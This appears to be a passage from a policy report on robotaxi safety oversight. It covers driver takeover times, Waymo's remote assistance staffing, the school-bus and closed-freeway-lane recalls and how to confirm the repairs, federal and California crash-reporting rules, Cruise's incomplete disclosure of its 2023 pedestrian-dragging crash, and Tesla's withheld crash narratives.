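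A driver can take over quickly and still cause a crash, for example by swerving without checking her mirrors. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 people in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but responded worse.

Few private owners have level 3 cars, so there is too little crash data to settle whether ten seconds is enough time to take over. A regulator should ask for the slowest takeover times as well as the average, measured in drivers who were absorbed in something else and not expecting an alert. The car also needs a safe response if nobody takes over, since stopping in a fast lane would create another danger.

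In the Tesla visibility crashes, the level 2 system alerted the driver just before impact or not at all. At level 3, a driver is allowed to look away and so depends entirely on the alert. Better driving wouldn't be enough to move such a system to level 3, because it would also have to detect its own failures several seconds in advance.

### Remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to alert, so it requests help from staff elsewhere. At Waymo, the software sends a request when it can't interpret something with confidence, such as a lane that may be closed. A remote agent looks at live images from the car's outside cameras, then answers the question, picks a lane or proposes a path. The software evaluates the response alongside its own sensor data, and it controls the steering and brakes throughout.

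A remote agent has to understand an unfamiliar street from a screen, without the sounds and sense of movement that a driver has. Experiments on drivers taking the wheel don't test this skill, because their participants are already in the car and have to act in seconds. An agent usually has more time if the car is waiting somewhere safe.

The agent's answer is delayed by the time the images and the answer take to travel over the network, and by the time the agent takes to pick up the request and decide. If the network takes half a second and the agent takes eight seconds, the answer describes the street as it was 8.5 seconds earlier. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will have moved about 12 metres in that time. The car therefore has to check the answer against the present scene, but this check won't always catch a bad answer, as one agent's mistake about a school bus showed.

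A remote agent also can't help when a car misreads a closed lane with high confidence, because the car won't request help. Remote staff therefore shouldn't be counted as a second check on every mile.

#### Staffing

*The Handoff Problem (Updated)* puts the number of Waymo agents on duty at about 70. In the spring of 2026, Waymo was reporting a fleet of more than 3,000 cars and giving about 500,000 rides a week. That works out to about one agent for every 43 cars, with each agent covering an average of roughly 43 rides an hour. This is only possible because most rides need little or no help.

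Whether 70 agents are enough depends on the busiest hour. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each asks for help once an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That keeps 25 agents busy. If a power cut triples the requests, the work requires 75. A shortage of only five agents makes the queue grow by 600 requests an hour, and after one hour a car waits more than four minutes for an answer. Waymo's staff fell behind in much the same way during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

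At the same ratio, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty for the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027. It could manage with fewer if its software requested help less often, but that reduction should come from better driving. If engineers only raise the threshold for requesting help, Waymo will need fewer agents but the risk will go up.

The number of staff required also helps to explain why Tesla leaves supervision of private cars to their owners. The blog post estimates that giving Tesla's 1.1 million Full Self-Driving customers Waymo-style help would take almost 2,000 agents on duty. That assumes owners use their cars 5% as intensively as a taxi, which is a guess, and that Teslas would need help no more often than Waymos do.

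#### What the companies told the Senate

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that some of the company's remote agents work in the United States and others abroad, including in the Philippines, but he didn't have the breakdown. He said the agents "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles". Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told the senators that his company also uses remote operators, and that nobody outside the vehicle can reach the controls for steering, starting and stopping. Tangermann (2026) reports both men's statements in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

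Ed Markey objected that agents abroad might work from out-of-date information, lack American driving licences or give hackers a way in. Waymo replied that its agents must hold a car or van licence, and that it reviews their driving records and randomly tests them for drugs. The licence requirement is sensible, but it doesn't show that an agent in another country knows what other drivers must do when a school bus in Texas flashes its lights.

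The quality and speed of an agent's answers matter more than the agent's location. A city official should ask what share of requests went unanswered for more than 30 seconds in the worst hour of the past year, how often agents gave a wrong answer, and how often the software caught the error. The official should also ask for the results of an unannounced drill in which many cars request help at once, with a slowed network and usual staffing.

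## Finding failures on the road and confirming the repair

Testing misses some failures, which appear only once the cars are carrying passengers. Anyone judging an operator needs to know how quickly it finds such a failure, what it does in the meantime and whether its repair works. The best evidence comes from two faults in Waymo's cars, which drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo filed recalls for both faults, and both recurred after it updated the software.

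### How a failure comes to light

Crashes are hard to miss. After a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, two federal agencies opened inquiries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But a car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake doesn't appear in crash statistics and someone has to find it another way.

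| Who noticed | Example | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | A car that slowed for a school bus and then drove on | Scenes that the software misread with full confidence |
| Police and bus cameras | 12 citations for passing school buses in autumn 2025 | Places with no cameras or patrols |
| Bystanders | Television footage of a Waymo going round a bus in Atlanta | Quiet streets |
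| Schools | Austin's list of 20 incidents in one school year | Districts that don't keep a list |
| Passengers | A ride through a freeway construction zone in May 2026 | Cars with nobody inside |

The operator has the most data because its cars record every trip, but its staff can't watch all of it. They rely on searches, and a search for school buses won't find a bus that the software mistook for a truck.

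Outside reports depend heavily on where the cameras are. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives the Austin school district's count of 20 incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman explains that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone had to see the car pass the bus. Other cities may have no reports only because they have no cameras.

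An outsider can estimate how much a company's monitoring misses by checking it against a separate source. Suppose bus cameras catch 20 violations, and the company had already flagged 12 of them. Its monitoring therefore catches about 60% of violations, so if it flagged 30 overall, the true total is about 50. This assumes that one source's misses are unrelated to the other's. If both miss more violations at dusk, the true total is higher.

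### From an event to a recall

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict where the cars drive or order an update. The Safety Board decides whether to issue a software recall, which is a formal notice to NHTSA that a safety defect exists.

| Fault | First known event | First restriction | Software update | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the filing | 5 to 17 November 2025 | December 2025 |
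| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | In development when filed | May 2026 |
| Closed lanes, spring | 11 April 2026 | After a review began on 20 April | 16 to 29 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Closed lanes, autumn | October 2026 | 11 November 2026, by state order | Interim update on 6 November | November 2026 |

The date of a recall is a poor guide to when the danger began or ended. All 3,067 robotaxis in the school bus recall had received the new software more than three weeks before Waymo filed, although Campus Safety Magazine wrote that the recall "removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road". The gap can be much longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a May 2025 recall of software that Waymo had started replacing the previous November. The number of vehicles recalled can also mislead, since it includes all the cars that ran the software, whether or not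 the fault affected their driving.

Waymo responded fastest to the flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company restricted driving that day at times and places where fast roads might flood, and four days later decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

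The restriction lowered the risk without changing how the car behaved when it reached deep water. It works only when forecasts and maps identify the road as a flood risk, so it would not help with a burst water main. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, followed by eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.

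### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a school bus that was letting children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children, and down its other side. A local television station showed the footage, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

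NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with this single media report as evidence. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, it had very likely done the same thing before. That inference was sensible, since a mistake that a passer-by happens to film is unlikely to be the only one.

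Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to stay stopped for a school bus and to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two goals had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

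A change to prediction can break a rule about stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gives a penalty of 50 for passing a stopped school bus and 60 for blocking one. The old software puts the chance that the car is blocking the bus at 10%, so the expected penalty for waiting is 6 and the car waits. The new software puts the chance at 90%, which raises the expected penalty for waiting to 54, so the car passes the bus. The penalties were badly chosen from the start, but they did no harm until an engineer changed the prediction software.

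A regression is a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that used to be correct. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before this release. The filing confirms that the failures were new that autumn. Koopman wrote that if they were, the earlier miles "clearly did not predict safety around school buses accurately".

#### The first repair

Waymo deserves credit for its monitoring, which found the first known event even though it led to no citation. In that event, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. It happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the descriptions differ enough that the two may be separate events. In October engineers noticed that the rate was rising and identified the cause. On 30 October the committee ordered an update outside the normal release schedule. All of the roughly 3,000 affected cars received it in the 13 days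 from 5 to 17 November, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

The last car was updated eight weeks after the first known event, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo counted 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. The chronology in its filing lists no restriction on driving near school buses, even after engineers knew the cause.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. That is a weak source because it is a reposted news article, but Koopman gives the same account. The district counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had issued an update, and reported another on 1 December. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses.

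Waymo said cautiously that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). But a parent could easily have taken the news of a recall and an update to mean that the cars would now stay stopped for school buses.

#### The wrong answer in January

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin encountered a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, reconstructed the encounter from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

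The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The Board, whose account is preliminary, hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

November's repair was meant to keep a car from driving on when its software classified it as blocking the bus. In January the car drove on after a person gave it a wrong answer, which the repair would not have prevented. The repair might therefore have passed a test of its own without making children in Austin any safer. Addressing Senator Markey's concern about staff abroad would not have prevented this error either, since the agent was not abroad.

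Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, and the company maintains that its cars were better than human drivers from the start. Koopman roughly calculates that they were perhaps ten times worse. Settling the disagreement would require dividing the number of times the cars and the human drivers each passed a stopped bus by the number of stopped buses each encountered.

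Only about 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, according to Koopman. A citation changes a driver's habits, but a fleet's cars all run similar software and will keep making the same mistake until engineers find the cause.

#### Did the later repairs work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, but the public version hides the total number of incidents.

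A majority of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it made them less frequent. If NHTSA had counted 18 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 22 in the 25 school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2 to about 0.9. The repair would have helped, but not enough. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without the real totals.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. To judge that, compare it with the 12 citations in just over seven weeks before the repair was complete, or about 1.65 a week. The 3/n rule gives the time without a citation that would support each claim with 95% confidence:

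| Claim about the repair | School weeks without a citation |
|---|---|
| The rate has fallen at all | 2 |
| It has at least halved | 4 |
| It is down by at least 90% | 18 |
| It is down by at least 99% | 180 |

The period from the end of March to early November contains about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. If Waymo is right, that is decent evidence that citations fell by about 90%, and much better evidence than the company had when it announced its first repair. The comparison assumes that Waymo's cars still drive as much at school times and that the cameras are still running. It also covers only violations that somebody caught, so NHTSA's hidden count would be more useful.

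### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with construction zones began in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026 and five more did so on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had changed its operations to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times (2026)).

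The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board met on 1 June and requested more information, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the cause as giving other freeway hazards priority over the closure "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Repairing the first fault requires changing the car's priorities, while repairing the second requires improving its perception.

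Unlike the school bus fault, this one wasn't a regression. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the weakness was probably there for years before Waymo's cars met enough closures to reveal it.

Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, ranked the zones higher against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a closure. The company began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Cars with the old software may not have used the freeways in those four days, since Waymo could have sent only updated ones.

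Nine days is little time to confirm a repair on real roads. The 13 spring entries fell on three days in a period of 38, or roughly one day in 13. Even if Waymo had run its normal freeway service for those nine days, there would have been about an even chance of seeing no entries with the old software. Its confidence in the repair must therefore have come mostly from simulation and track tests, which the filing doesn't describe.

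#### October and November

The repair may have held through the summer. The first event in Waymo's next recall was on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service resumed. If there were none earlier, the June update probably helped, because the spring rate would have produced about eight bad days over those 14 weeks. But Waymo was restoring the service gradually, so its cars may have met fewer closures.

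Eight closed-lane events followed between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all traffic behind them. The car tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

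Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both passenger service and driverless testing. A spokesman for the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where workers and equipment were present.

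When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company must prove its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the restriction is lifted.

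Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 24 times in seven months, and the entries continued after each of three attempts to prevent them, so Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to accept. They may well be rare per mile, but a road worker cares how often a car that reaches a closure drives into it, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the closed-lane recall had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

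The second recall is for a fault involving police officers directing traffic by hand, and this one did lead to a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. Waymo finished the update for that fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Repairs that move the problem

The school bus fault and some of the closed-lane entries happened because one sensible goal overrode another. A car should avoid blocking a bus, but not by passing its stop arm, and it should avoid freeway hazards, but not by driving into a work zone. Engineers can test each goal separately and find nothing wrong, because the failure appears only when both apply at once. A test therefore has to combine them, for example by having an ambulance approach a stopped school bus from behind.

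Changing the order of priorities can also cause the opposite mistake. A car that now treats every cone as a closure might brake hard on a freeway for a cone that fell off a truck, and be hit from behind. A car that never moves while stopped for a school bus might trap a fire engine. Before accepting a repair, a regulator should ask how often the new software stops when it shouldn't, as well as how often it fails to stop when it should.

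A company can also reduce the number of incidents without improving how the car handles closures. Suppose a fleet meets 500 closures a week and enters 1 in 250 of them, or two a week. If better maps let the cars avoid 80% of the closures, entries fall to one every two and a half weeks. That makes the fleet safer, and Waymo was right to seek it. But a car that meets a closure is still as likely to drive in as before, and the remaining closures will be the unplanned ones, such as a lane that police have just shut after a crash. This may be why the update of 6 November did not prevent the entries of 9 November.

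Five cars entered closures on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. This grouping points to another weakness. Human drivers make such mistakes one at a time, but cars with the same software will tend to misread the same site in the same way. Unlike human drivers, though, a fleet can warn all its other cars as soon as one goes wrong. Waymo should be able to close a stretch of freeway to its whole fleet within minutes of the first car entering a closure, and a regulator should ask it to demonstrate this.

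### Evidence to require before service resumes

Waymo should begin by reproducing the failure. It can run the old software in simulation on recordings from the cars that went wrong, and check that the software drives into the closure again. If the old software now stops, the simulation is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new software doesn't show that the repair works. Waymo should do this separately for closures that its cars didn't recognise and closures that they recognised but ranked too low.

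The test should use closures that an outside reviewer has kept secret, including some marked only by police cars or a ramp sign, as well as the recorded events. Engineers used the recorded events to write the repair, so passing those alone isn't enough. Seven cars at one site count as one closure, since the aim is to find out how the software handles places that are new to it.

The test must also include the remote staff. For school buses, the company could mix recorded scenes of buses with and without active signals into its agents' normal work and count the wrong answers. If agents are wrong once in 500 times and receive 1,000 queries a week about stopped buses, they would give the cars about two wrong answers a week. A second agent could check each "No", but that would help less if both agents see the same blurred picture. It would be safer for the car to keep waiting while its own cameras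 show flashing lights.

After that, the cars should return to real freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as Waymo is now doing. The company should report how many different closures the cars met, how many they would have entered if the specialist hadn't intervened, and how often they braked for no reason. Any claim that the cars handle closures reliably should include a failure rate, and supervised driving alone is unlikely to provide the thousands of closures needed to prove that the rate is low.

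Driverless service can then resume on a few freeways, with a rule set in advance by the regulator for when it must stop. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He suggests something like the points system for human drivers, under which a person with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence. The idea is good, but the points should depend on how many buses or closures the cars have encountered, because a simple total would penalize a large fleet for its size and let a small fleet with a higher violation rate keep operating.

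The company shouldn't be the only one counting incidents. Road crews, the highway patrol and school districts with bus cameras can each keep their own list, and the regulator can compare those lists with the operator's. If a car enters a closure again, the cars should go back to supervised driving until engineers have explained why. The restriction for school buses can be much narrower. Keeping driverless cars off their routes for a few hours on school days costs a taxi company little, so Waymo should have agreed to Austin's request while its repair was still unproven.

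## Checking what operators disclose

Almost every figure about a driverless fleet comes from the company that runs it. Outsiders can check some figures against police records or bus camera footage, but they have no independent record of a near miss on an empty street or a car's request for remote help. Anyone relying on a company's figures therefore needs to know what it must report, what it may keep secret, and how candid it has been before.

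### The federal crash order

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
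|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
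| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

An automated car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The deadline for reporting a crash starts when a company hears of it from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will hear of more crashes than one that waits for complaints, so crash counts are a poor way to rank driver assistance systems.

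Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA had set a five-day deadline for less serious ones in 2023, according to Walters and Watkins (2023) in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The amendment gave companies five days for all serious crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and ended the requirement to report level 2 crashes whose only serious result was a tow. NHTSA explained in a 2026 filing that it wanted to reduce paperwork and concentrate on safety-critical information.

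The new threshold also changes the mix of crashes in the data. A $600 dent counts if a robotaxi backs into a parked car, but not if a human driver rolls into a waiting robotaxi. A company may therefore appear to be at fault in a larger share of its reported crashes than before June 2025, even if its cars drive the same way.

### What the order leaves out

The largest omission is mileage. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, counts 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in the preceding 12 months. Since 2021 they have reported 1,352 in California and 237 in Texas. Those totals can't show whether the cars crash more often per mile in California, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far the cars drove in either state.

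Suppose an operator reports 60 crashes one year and 90 the next. The increase could accompany a big improvement or a serious decline:

| | First year | Second year, if the fleet grew quickly | Second year, if it grew slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 60 million | 22.5 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The order also leaves out near misses, traffic violations and calls for remote help. For example, Waymo did not have to file a crash report when its car drove round the school bus in Atlanta, because the car hit nobody.

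Companies may know of many more incidents than they have to report. In its June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office relayed accounts from former Tesla workers who had labelled video from cars running Full Self-Driving. They described cars failing to avoid a construction zone and nearly hitting children. The accounts come from critics and don't show how often such failures happen, but Tesla could calculate that from the same video.

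Remote driving creates another gap. If a remote worker has been steering for a minute when the car crashes, the automated system may have been off for the whole 30-second period, in which case the order would not apply.

Even the crash reports that companies file need checking. NHTSA warns on its data page that some companies classified level 2 systems as automated driving systems in earlier reports, or automated driving systems as level 2.

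### The Cruise case

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, shows how a company can file a report on time and still omit the most important fact. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis, but both documents contain much that is damaging to the company.

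#### What the car did

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, then almost immediately moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

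Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

The car moved because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. The woman was lying so low that the lidar sensors could see only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it was designed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car finally stopped because the software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

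#### What Cruise told each agency

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging in a group message at 3:45 a.m. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a 45-second video of it, and more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials. In notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA, staff called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

| Who | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them the dragging |
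|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A 10:30 a.m. video call in which the video failed before the dragging; the full video at 1:40 p.m.; a written report at 2:37 p.m. that left the dragging out | On video on 3 October, in writing on 3 November |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | An 11:30 a.m. meeting with a video whose ending is in dispute | On video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call at about 12:30 p.m. that left it out | On video on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
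| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | A 3:30 p.m. meeting with the full video, replayed several times | On 3 October, when officials asked |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | In a blog post on 24 October |

In each meeting with officials, Cruise planned to play the video and wait for questions. This plan failed whenever the internet connection failed, because nobody described what the officials had missed. An earlier call with the mayor's office failed for the same reason. The city officials at the 3:30 p.m. meeting saw the video clearly and immediately asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath.

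The DMV, the state motor vehicle department, says the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present remember playing the whole video, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer couldn't establish whether they had. Two of the staff also recalled the presenter mentioning a "minimal risk condition". An official could know that this meant a safe stop without guessing that the car had dragged someone before reaching it.

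The written reports to NHTSA are less open to dispute. The form required details of what happened before, during and after the crash, but the first report left out the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it said he didn't know about the dragging, but a company lawyer who did know was among those asked to approve the report. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for updates and was told about the woman's medical condition. He took this to mean nothing had changed and filed the same description again. Cruise added the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for it.

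#### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise staff and contractors, but no regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The firm found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

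The best argument for that conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide it. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so this doesn't reveal what each employee was thinking. Still, a regulator should give the admission more weight than the findings of a law firm the company hired.

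#### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The agreement on the criminal fine lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. Cruise had also offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a separate case.

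The two federal penalties total about $2,100 for each recalled car, which is small compared with the loss of the California service. In December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost and the competition. The crash was therefore not the only reason Cruise closed, but the company never regained its California permit to carry passengers without a driver.

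#### Two separate failures

The technical failure was that the car's software made it move after the collision. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car still, and engineers could test it by simulating collisions with people lying on the road.

The failure to disclose had a different cause and needed a different remedy. Cruise's omission in October was the most serious but not the only one. As part of its settlement with NHTSA, the company reviewed its past crash reports and had to add details about the automated system's role to four other reports.

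By not disclosing the dragging, Cruise also exposed other people to the technical fault. Its cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash, with software that responded to a side impact in the same way. The DMV could have acted on 3 October if it had known about the dragging then.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit both for the car's behaviour and for the company's attempt to cover it up. The car's behaviour would have justified action even if the company had been completely open.

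In crash statistics, the event counts as one collision with a serious injury, whether or not the car dragged the woman afterwards. Only a written account or a video shows whether it did. The written account, called the narrative on the federal form, is therefore one of the most valuable parts of a crash report, but it is also one of the few parts a company may ask to keep secret.

### Tesla's redacted narratives

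Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and a list of crashes that anyone can download, so researchers have been able to recount its crashes and test different assumptions. It doesn't publish how often its cars ask for remote help, how many freeway closures they meet, or the safety targets a new release has to reach.

In February 2026, Tesla was the only operator withholding its entire crash narratives as confidential, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reported that Tesla released all 17 narratives in May, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* confirms this, drawing on TechCrunch's reading of the NHTSA data.

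Much of what Tesla had withheld was in its favour. Electrek judged that the automated system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes. In several, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla, and the average speed across all 17 crashes was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, which reproduced the narratives.

Two of the narratives are less reassuring because they describe crashes in which a remote worker was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin wouldn't move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote worker took control and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote worker drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla had filed 22 reports by July 2026, and Electrek (2026) found that a report on a Houston crash was the first to list the driver as remote.

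These crashes appear to contradict Lars Moravy's Senate testimony in February 2026 that nobody outside a Tesla could reach its driving controls. He may have meant hackers, but two crashes under remote control had already happened, and senators who had read the narratives could have asked him about them.

### The commercial case for secrecy

A company can have good reasons to withhold details. A written account of a crash might show competitors how its software ranks hazards, where its sensors struggle or when it hands control to remote staff. Disclosing software versions could let them track how fast its engineers fix faults. A new operator may also worry that newspapers will exaggerate minor collisions. Injured people have an interest in privacy too.

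NHTSA lets a company claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. The agency publishes the rest because police reports and public crash databases already contain similar information. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers secret and justify the claim.

That is a sensible compromise, but withholding a whole narrative goes well beyond it. A narrative such as "The car reversed into a pole at 2 mph" reveals no trade secret. Four competitors published their narratives while Tesla withheld its own, and one of them, Waymo, still runs the largest service. Tesla's own release also weakens any claim that the narratives had to stay secret.

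The software version is a harder case, because anyone judging the vehicle needs it to see whether crashes cluster after an update. An operator could label its releases A, B and C in public and give NHTSA the real names. Near misses may also need some protection, since a company that expects news coverage of every one has a reason to record fewer. The company could give the details to the regulator in confidence and publish the totals.

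### California's rules

California fills some of the federal gaps. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the regulations the state adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies no longer file disengagement reports, but they must now report the miles they drive. Anyone applying to run a commercial service must also give the DMV a structured safety case.

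California's reporting rules differ for cars in testing and cars in commercial service, which the state calls deployment. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the schedule.

| Report | Driverless testing | Driverless commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Same format and deadlines as the federal order | The same |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
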